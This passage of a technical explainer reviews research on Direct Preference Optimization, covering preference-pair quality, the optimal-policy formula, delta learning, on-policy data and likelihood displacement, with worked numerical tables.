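| Formula for the best generator | exact | exact, but for paths | exact |
| Partition function cancels | exact | exact | exact |
| Log-probabilities | exact | denoising errors on made-up paths | sampled lower bounds |
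| Loss for one pair | exact | upper bound from one noise level | biased upwards by sampling noise |

Both outputs in a pair must still share a prompt. The loss still starts at 0.693 for every pair, provided both models receive the same noise or masks.

Working with paths changes the KL penalty slightly. The divergence between two distributions over paths is at least as large as the divergence between the corresponding distributions over final images, so the penalty also covers changes in how the generator reaches an image, even if the image stays the same.

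The concern about using lower bounds is harder to dismiss. DPO pushes down the estimate for rejected outputs, and a lower bound such as the ELBO can fall while the true log-probability stays the same. A generator could therefore reach a large estimated margin without making the rejected output as improbable as the margin implies. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability is negligible for a well-trained model, but DPO training can widen that gap.

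## How good the preference pairs need to be

DPO accepts any two outputs that share an input and carry a label. Developers have labelled the 20 Questions pairs with a formula, used a large model to rewrite medical questions, and had website visitors compare images. A developer with a limited budget has to decide whether to spend it on improving the chosen outputs, finding worse rejected ones, making the labels more reliable or drawing fresh samples from the generator. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded that the quality of the chosen outputs matters most.

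Nearly all the experiments below trained chat models and scored their responses to general requests. The theory applies to any output, but the effects could be larger or smaller for exam questions or images.

### The optimum for a given set of pairs

Take a single input x. Suppose the chosen outputs come from a distribution π_w and the rejected outputs come from another distribution π_l, and the draws are independent. Pan and colleagues proved that the DPO loss is then lowest when

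π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Their proof differentiates the loss with respect to the probability of every output. A shorter route is to consider two outputs, a and b. The data contains a chosen over b with probability π_w(a) × π_l(b), and b chosen over a with probability π_w(b) × π_l(a). If m is the implicit reward of a minus that of b, these pairs contribute

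−π_w(a) π_l(b) log σ(m) − π_w(b) π_l(a) log σ(−m)

to the loss. This is lowest when σ(m) equals the share of these pairs in which a is the chosen output, which gives

m = log (π_w(a) / π_l(a)) − log (π_w(b) / π_l(b))

The first term depends only on a and the second only on b. An implicit reward of log(π_w / π_l) plus any constant therefore minimises the loss for all pairs of outputs at once. Setting β log(π / π_ref) equal to this reward gives the formula. Independent draws produce a Bradley–Terry model in which an output's strength is π_w / π_l, so there is no need to assume that model separately.

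The table works through an example with three outputs, in which the rejected outputs come from the reference policy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference and rejected | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Chosen | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen ÷ rejected | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

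When β is 1, multiplying the reference by the ratio gives the chosen distribution. When β is 0.5, the ratio is squared, and the products are 1.25, 0.3 and 0.08, which normalise to 0.77, 0.18 and 0.05. At the common setting of 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power and A gets almost all the probability. Real training stops long before it reaches such an optimum, but a small β still pushes the model towards a distribution much more concentrated on A than the chosen one.

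Pan and colleagues also show that this generator maximises the RLHF objective with log(π_w / π_l) as the reward. An output therefore scores well if it is more common among chosen outputs than among rejected ones, whatever the reason. If the chosen exam questions happen to be longer than the rejected ones, longer questions will score higher.

### Pairs that break the assumption

When developers make pairs by rewriting, the two outputs are not independent, because each original appears only with its own rewrites. If ScaleQuest's data contains a geometry problem and an algebra problem, each paired with its rewrite, no comparison links geometry to algebra. The loss therefore constrains how each rewrite compares with its original, but not the balance between the two subjects. The rewrite is also always the preferred output, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

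Sampling two outputs and labelling the better one as chosen breaks the assumption too. If the chosen output is mediocre, the rejected one must be worse, so each output carries information about the other. Most preference datasets also have only one pair per input. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to what a network might learn from many similar inputs.

Pan and colleagues also prove that a training step leaves the probability of an output unchanged if that output never appears in the pairs, and they conclude that the data must include very good outputs. This theorem needs similar care because its proof treats each output as if it had its own adjustable value. In a real network, all outputs share the same parameters, so training on some changes the probability of others. Without this, DPO could not improve responses to new prompts.

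### Better chosen outputs or worse rejected ones

The formula treats the chosen and rejected distributions symmetrically, so it doesn't by itself imply that one matters more. Pan and colleagues' argument is about typical data. Suppose one set of rejected outputs is dull and another is nonsensical. If neither kind appears among the chosen outputs, training on either set gives similar generators, because both kinds end up with little probability either way.

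Their experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open chat model with SFT but no preference training. For each prompt they collected five responses and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low or worst. They then varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time. The table gives results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, averaged over three runs. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the length-controlled win rate against a strong model's responses. MMLU tests knowledge, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions.

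| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
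| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Raising the quality of the chosen responses from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, while lowering the quality of the rejected responses from high to worst added only 2.9. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the gains were 5.7 and 1.3 points.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2. The rejected responses mattered slightly more on IFEval and GSM8K, where improving the chosen responses added 0.9 and 1.1 points, and making the rejected ones worse added 1.4 on each. Averaged over all five benchmarks, improving the chosen responses added 4.4 points and making the rejected ones worse added 2.3. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the rejected responses change, but on UltraFeedback three of the five scores rise at every step as those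 responses get worse.

Improving the chosen responses also widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the researchers ran another experiment to separate the effect of their quality from the effect of the gap. The two columns on the left show the reward model's scores, where less negative is better.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
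| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Raising the chosen responses' score helped much more than widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. With a gap of about 3.5, raising the chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 added 8.7 points. With a gap of about 1.4, raising it from −6.59 to −3.56 added 7.1. When the chosen responses stayed the same, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8.

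This is good evidence that a very wide gap isn't needed. The evidence is weaker for narrow gaps, because none of these datasets has a narrow gap on average. If the scores behave like Bradley–Terry rewards, a response that scores 1.34 higher than another wins about 79% of comparisons.

### When DPO turns into SFT

Pan and colleagues also analysed a setting in which the chosen outputs stay fixed and the generator keeps writing new rejected ones during training. They found that DPO then comes close to SFT on the chosen outputs. For small β,

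gradient of the DPO loss ≈ (β/2) × gradient of [ SFT loss + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

A small β keeps the weight on every pair near 0.5, so training pushes down all the rejected outputs about equally hard. Those outputs are the generator's own samples, and the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over such samples because the probabilities add up to one. The pushes therefore cancel, and only the pull towards the chosen outputs and a weak KL penalty remain.

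The experimental results matched the theory. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and this version of DPO scored 37.6. On the other four benchmarks, the two scored within a point of each other.

Ordinary DPO on stored pairs did better than SFT on the same chosen responses, though. DPO with the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected had a similar AlpacaEval 2 score, 36.5, but scored 3.2 points higher on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. So the generator seems to learn something from rejected responses when they come from elsewhere and are clearly bad.

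### Learning from weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained models on pairs in which both responses were poor. They hypothesise that the difference in quality within a pair, the delta, can improve a generator even if the chosen output is no better than what the generator already produces.

The first test used a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings in both responses left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

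The generator had learned to write more headings rather than three, as the formula predicts for a small β. A developer who slightly prefers two-step problems to one-step problems may likewise get a generator that writes problems with far too many steps.

The main experiments used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. Allen AI built its original preference data for this model from the responses of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but used no judge, taking every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one. The averages in the table cover 11 benchmarks.

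| Preference data | Chosen model's average | Trained model's average | Chosen model on GSM8K | Trained model on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 | – | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Original data | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

The cheap pairs worked as well as the original ones. The second row is the most striking, because the chosen responses came from a model that scored 10 points lower than the generator on GSM8K, yet the generator improved by nearly 4 points. The best row is a little less surprising than it looks. Qwen 2.5 3B has about the same average as the untrained generator, but it was a much stronger teacher in mathematics, scoring 63.1 on MATH compared with the generator's 31.2.

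SFT on weak responses usually made the model worse. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it to 64.5.

The researchers also proved a simple version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector, and its accuracy depends on the angle between it and the true vector. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Since the better teacher is closer to the true vector, the difference between the teachers points partly in the true vector's direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference is error, but in a space with many dimensions it is unlikely to align with the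 student's errors. Training has to stop before the student learns the teachers' errors.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Geng and colleagues' results and the formula both contradict Pan and colleagues' claim that it would be unreasonable to expect a generator to become much better than its chosen outputs. In the next example, the generator starts out better than both sources of data, and A is again the best output.

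| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chosen | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Rejected | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

SFT that fitted the chosen outputs exactly would cut the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.3. DPO raises it to 0.62, because A is still more common among the chosen outputs than among the rejected ones.

The ceiling exists when the rejected outputs come from the generator itself, because their effect then cancels and DPO behaves like SFT. Geng and colleagues tested nearly the reverse. The chosen responses came from Llama 3.1 8B, the model in training, and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and it fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. The gain is small, but nearly all of it must come from the rejected responses.

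The two papers' experimental results conflict less than their main claims do. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, even the low-over-worst pairs raised the average of the five benchmarks by 5.3 points, more than half the gain from the best pairs. Geng and colleagues agree that the quality of the chosen responses matters up to a point. They compared all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than better ones. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the generator's own, further improvements added little.

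It is less clear why Pan and colleagues saw AlpacaEval 2 scores keep rising with the quality of the chosen responses. They may have been measuring something different, because they picked the best response separately for each prompt, while Geng and colleagues took all the chosen responses from one model. The benchmark probably matters too, since chosen quality had a much larger effect on AlpacaEval 2 than on other benchmarks.

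Two of Geng and colleagues' pairings made the generator worse than before training. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The rejected responses were far better than the generator's own, and the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that DPO was training the generator to avoid good behaviour. An excellent model's second-best outputs may therefore make poor rejected examples.

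### Filtering out poor chosen outputs

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) argues that a bad output labelled as chosen does more harm than a good one labelled as rejected. A generator has many good outputs, so losing a few matters little, but raising the probability of a bad output takes probability away from all the others.

fDPO filters the preference pairs before every pass through the data. The current generator writes a response to each prompt, and a reward model compares it with the chosen response. If the generator's response scores higher, fDPO permanently drops the pair, so chosen responses need higher scores to stay in the data as the generator improves.

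The researchers tested fDPO on small Pythia models. They made one dataset by sampling two responses and choosing the better, and a higher-quality one by choosing the best of 16. DPO did worse on an equal mixture of the two than on the higher-quality data alone, whereas PPO with a reward model did about equally well on both. With filtering, DPO on the mixture matched DPO on the higher-quality data.

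They also tried a more realistic mixture of Anthropic's dialogue data, with a quarter of the responses from the original dataset and the rest from the SFT model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the DPO model beat the SFT model 54.3% of the time on the helpfulness data, and the fDPO model beat it 62.8% of the time. On the harmlessness data, the figures were 89.1% and 94.4%.

This rule would discard many of the pairs that Geng and colleagues found useful, because it ignores the rejected output. The two findings probably differ because most of Morimura and colleagues' rejected responses came from the SFT model, which was also the starting point for DPO. That is close to the case in which DPO behaves like SFT and poor chosen outputs limit how much the generator improves. The rule therefore makes most sense when both outputs come from the generator or a similar model. The rule also needs a reward model,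 which DPO was designed to avoid.

A different kind of filter, useful in either case, checks that the chosen output is better than the rejected one. ALFA got a few more diagnoses right with this filter. ScaleQuest could have benefited from it too, because one of the rewriters it tested didn't make problems more solvable.

### Wrong labels

Geng and colleagues labelled the larger model's response as the better one in every pair, although a smaller model sometimes writes the better response. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of these labels. When the researchers relabelled the same responses with GPT-4o and trained again, the average score was 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. The disputed labels, about one in five, therefore did not visibly lower the average, although GPT-4o's labels gave a higher TruthfulQA score (62.4, compared with 57.7).

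The loss helps explain this tolerance. Suppose one output should win 90% of comparisons, and 20% of all labels are reversed at random. It then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the margin that minimises the loss falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. Random errors shrink the margin, but it still favours the right output as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

Systematic errors are more serious because they don't average out. If a judge always prefers longer questions, more data from the same judge will only reinforce that preference in the generator. In the exam-question study, an incorrect answer key would have affected every pair that used the question.

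### Pairs with a small gap

A label is more likely to be wrong when the gap between the two responses is small. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have ratings less than one point apart. They sorted the dataset into three groups by gap, trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, and found that performance fell as the gap narrowed.

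Geng and colleagues found that scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues saw little benefit from widening gaps that were already substantial. A pair needs a clear difference, but a very large one adds little. For a question generator, this supports setting a minimum gap, as the mathematics tutoring study did.

Many developers delete pairs with a small gap. Pang and colleagues instead keep them for SFT on the chosen response, which doesn't depend on knowing which response is better. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on the clearer pairs, from the widest gap to the narrowest, and then SFT on the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5.

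| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

The study describes these gains as consistent, but on Arena-Hard the Llama model did worse than with plain DPO. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 14.4 to 6.5, which is below plain DPO. The results are some evidence that ambiguous pairs contain useful examples, but they don't show that the method works reliably in general.

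Two outputs can also have a small gap because their wording is nearly identical. Such pairs can make DPO lower the probability of the chosen output, as the next section explains.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Many developers prefer on-policy pairs, which contain the generator's own outputs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that whether this is a good idea depends on how good those outputs are. They gave three models two rounds of DPO, using either stored UltraFeedback responses (off-policy) or fresh samples (on-policy) in each round. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

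| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT) | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama, which had already been through extensive post-training, did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr did best with stored responses in the first round and its own in the second. Phi-2 did best with stored responses in both rounds, but the differences between its scores are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so chance could move a score near 5% by almost a point.

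Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model rarely produces a good response, so it needs varied examples from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it already produces good responses and gains more from high-quality pairs.

To test whether the origin or the quality of the responses was responsible, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama, which were off-policy for Zephyr but better and less varied than the stored responses. In the first round, Llama's responses added 5.4 points, Zephyr's own added 5.6, and the stored ones added 12.7. In a second round, after training on stored responses, Llama's responses added 8.6 points, more stored responses added 3.0, and Zephyr's own added 12.5. Much of the apparent advantage of on-policy data therefore came from its quality, though Zephyr's own responses still did better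 than Llama's in the second round.

The study also offers a quick test for choosing between the two kinds of data. For each prompt, a preference model compares two of the generator's outputs with two stored ones. If it prefers the generator's outputs in more than half of these comparisons, the developer should use on-policy pairs.

The generator's responses won 62% of comparisons with stored responses for Llama and 23% for Phi-2. For Zephyr, the share rose from 40% to 66% after a round of training on stored responses, in line with the results. The test failed once, when Zephyr won 58% of comparisons after a round of on-policy training but still benefited more from stored responses. Since the result depends on the stored data as well as the model, a "stage" describes how the two compare rather than how far training has progressed. A developer could apply the same test to a question generator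 by comparing its questions with those in an existing collection, provided the judge is reliable.

Pan and colleagues added on-policy rejected responses to their stored preference pairs. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the chosen responses were high quality, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were low quality. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain in either case.

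### Two recipes from 2026

Some developers still use DPO as the final stage of training. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models that reason before they answer. Their post-training consists of SFT followed by DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

The project builds training data only with models whose open-source licences are compatible with its own release. This rules out Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and the OpenAI GPT models that are available only as a service. Developers under such restrictions can particularly benefit from the finding that pairs from small open models can match pairs that depend on GPT-4o.

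Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model from the Chinese company Bilibili. The report compares it mainly with models from 2023 and 2024, so the recipe may be older than the report. After SFT, the developers trained the model for one pass on more than 100,000 preference pairs with β = 0.1. They made the pairs differently for each of three goals:

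- For writing, the model produced several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scored them.
- For instructions with definite constraints, such as a length limit, people wrote and labelled the pairs.
- For safety, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one was the SFT model's normal reply.

The developers first used human-written refusals, which were very improbable under the SFT model. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to make the SFT model write the refusals itself. These refusals worked better as chosen outputs and didn't have the same side effects.

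The formula for the optimum suggests why. When people write the chosen responses and the model writes the rejected ones, traits typical of human writing are more common among the chosen responses, so DPO rewards those traits along with the refusal. When the model writes both, the responses share a style and differ mainly in whether they refuse.

The finding comes from chat refusals in one small model, but the Socratic questions in the debugging study had the same weakness, because GPT-4 wrote only the faulty ones. A developer could instead prompt the generator to write both a good question and a faulty one, then check that the good one is better.

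## When the preferred output becomes less likely

In the worked example for the DPO loss, with β = 0.1, training raised the chosen output's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowered the rejected output's from −38 to −41. If training had instead lowered them to −42 and −45 respectively, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss would be the same, but the chosen output would be about a seventh as probable as it was before training.

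Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this outcome likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports it on test data as well as training data. *ACPO* (2026) reports that, in a model that takes images as input, the implicit reward of the chosen outputs rose briefly under DPO and then declined.

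Displacement matters because training also changes the probability of outputs similar to the preferred one, and any probability they lose must shift to other outputs. Making one particular question with a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ even less likely would have no noticeable effect by itself.

### Where the probability can go

The DPO loss doesn't determine where the preferred output's lost probability goes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a generator minimises the loss, its probability can be redistributed in any way among outputs that appear in no preference pair without changing the loss.

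The generator can also easily lower the loss without making the chosen output more likely. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, give an example in which the reference policy assigns the chosen output a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Halving the rejected output's probability to 0.05 widens the margin as much as doubling the chosen output's to 0.8. The margin can keep growing through the rejected output because its log-probability has no lower limit, whereas the chosen output's probability can't exceed 1. When they trained a small Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected outputs fell, as did the total probability of each pair.

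This explains why the loss allows displacement, but not why training causes it, since each step pushes the chosen output's probability up. Kim and colleagues suggest that pairs interfere with each other. After one step on a single pair, the chosen output became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but after one step on many pairs at once, many of the chosen outputs became less likely. They suspect that outputs with related meanings lower each other's probability.

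### Displacement from a single pair

Interference can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one pair of one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with a pair such as "No" preferred to "Never". The table shows four of their cases, averaged over several runs. The last two columns give the tokens whose probability had increased most since the start of DPO.

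| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the preferred token | Gained most after 5 steps | Gained most after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes (+0.40) | "No" and "no" after a space (+0.44, +0.40) |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes (+0.53) | "yes" after a space (+0.69) |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure (+0.79) | Sure (+0.86) |
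| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Yes (+0.88) | Yes (+0.71) |

The first row is the most striking because training a model to answer "No" made "Yes" much more likely. Razin and colleagues call a shift to an opposite answer catastrophic, and a shift to an equally good output benign.

The details make the result a bit less alarming. In the first row, "Yes" gained probability early on, but by step 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front, which means the same as the preferred answer. The falls are also measured from the highest point in training rather than from the start, and in the last two rows the preferred token still ended up far more likely than before DPO.

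### Why similar outputs cause it

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and it has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the hidden vector, and tokens with higher scores are more probable. A DPO step on one-token answers moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

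Suppose each token's vector has only two numbers, and the first represents how positive the token is. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). The table shows what happens when the hidden vector moves by half this difference.

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Never | −1.5 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
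| Yes | +1.5 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 2 to about 5.4, so the loss has fallen. But "No" differs from "Never" mainly in being less negative, and "Yes" is less negative still.

Training also adjusts the token vectors, which directly raises the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues proved that if only the token vectors changed, the preferred token could never become less likely in this one-pair setting. Displacement occurs when the change in the hidden vector outweighs this effect, which is more likely when the two tokens' vectors are similar.

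For longer outputs, the hidden vectors at every position matter too. Let a be the sum of these vectors over the chosen output and b the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = a · b − a · a

The score comes from a theorem in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient. It is an approximation because the researchers replaced all the coefficients with 1, although only about 69% of them were positive.

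The score also depends on the lengths of the two outputs. If every hidden vector were the same unit vector, a chosen output of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000. Swapping the two would give 20,000 − 40,000 = −20,000. A second version of the score uses averages instead of sums to reduce this effect.

To test the score, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by similarity, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained a model on each set. The log-probability of the chosen outputs fell more for sets with higher scores, and rose for the set with the least similar pairs.

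### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

*Smaug*, a 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues, had already linked displacement to pairs that differ by only a few tokens. Razin and colleagues accept that such pairs can cause it in controlled settings. In their UltraFeedback experiment, however, the number of edits between the two outputs did not predict displacement.

Small edits are risky because the DPO loss does little to stop the text that both outputs share from becoming less likely. One of ScaleQuest's pairs contains two versions of a problem that could both begin "Of ten survivors, four are men, and there are". The log-probability of this opening is part of both outputs' log-probabilities, so it cancels in the margin. If training lowered it by 5, both problems would become far less likely, but the loss wouldn't change. The words after the edit don't cancel exactly, because they follow slightly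 different text, but the upward and downward pushes on their probabilities mostly offset each other.

### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues also found harmful displacement when trying to make chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge labelled refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one.

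DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell similarly on test requests. Llama had refused twice, in slightly different words, to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme. After training to prefer one refusal over the other, it wrote the email.

The researchers tried three remedies. One added an SFT term to the loss. Another replaced the data with pairs in which one response refused and the other complied. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

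| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on refusal–compliance pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 |

Adding the SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. This is surprising because the chosen responses still became much less likely after filtering. Most of the probability they lost must have gone to other refusals. A fall in the chosen log-probability can therefore be a sign of harm, but it does not measure how much harm was done.

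But filtering left only about 18 of roughly 370 pairs, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers kept more than 15%. They also used the highest learning rate at which training was stable, 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiment. The experiment shows that displacement can undo the purpose of training, but the effect may be much smaller in ordinary runs.

### Probability flowing to likely outputs

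Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another way training can move probability to unintended outputs. When training lowers one token's probability, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of those tokens gains most. They call this the squeezing effect.

The next table shows a step of size 1 that only pushes a token down, in a vocabulary of four.

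| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing A down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

D's probability could fall by at most 0.01, so nearly all of A's 0.10 gain came from B and C. Pushing down A, which was already likely, spread probability among the alternatives. This is a reason to prefer on-policy rejected outputs, because the generator is more likely to write them.

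Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models trained on 5,000 pairs. During DPO, the chosen outputs, the rejected outputs and rephrased versions of both all became less likely. The researchers also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen text. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was becoming more confident in its existing first choices, whether or not they were good, which may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. However, many DPO runs make only one pass through the data.

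The squeezing effect alone doesn't explain displacement. Razin and colleagues point out that for one-token answers to the same prompt, the upward push on the chosen token counteracts this effect. In longer outputs, the upward and downward pushes act in different contexts after the first token that differs, so they needn't balance.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected outputs before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer so unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one with ordinary SFT, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The drawback is that the generator first learns to imitate bad outputs. For a problem writer, that could mean learning to write unsolvable problems and relying on DPO to remove them.

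*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead reduces the gradient from rejected outputs that are already very unlikely. Making them even less likely improves the generator little, so this should lose less useful training signal than reducing the gradient for every pair.

### Changing the loss to protect the chosen output

The simplest protection is an SFT term:

L = L_DPO − α × average of log π_θ(y_w | x)

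The setting α determines its strength. *Smaug* introduced a different protection, DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen output is less likely than under the reference policy:

L = −average of log σ( margin − λ × max(0, −implicit reward of y_w) )

Cho and colleagues propose a third, Bounded DPO, which replaces the generator's probability for the rejected output with a mixture of that probability and the reference policy's. With equal weights, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the generator's probability for the rejected output soon does little to reduce the loss.

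The table shows each loss applied to the two generators from the start of this section, with α = 1, λ = 5 and an equal mixture.

| Loss | Start (−40, −38) | Chosen more likely (−38, −41) | Chosen less likely (−42, −45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 40.693 | 38.474 | 42.474 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.974 |
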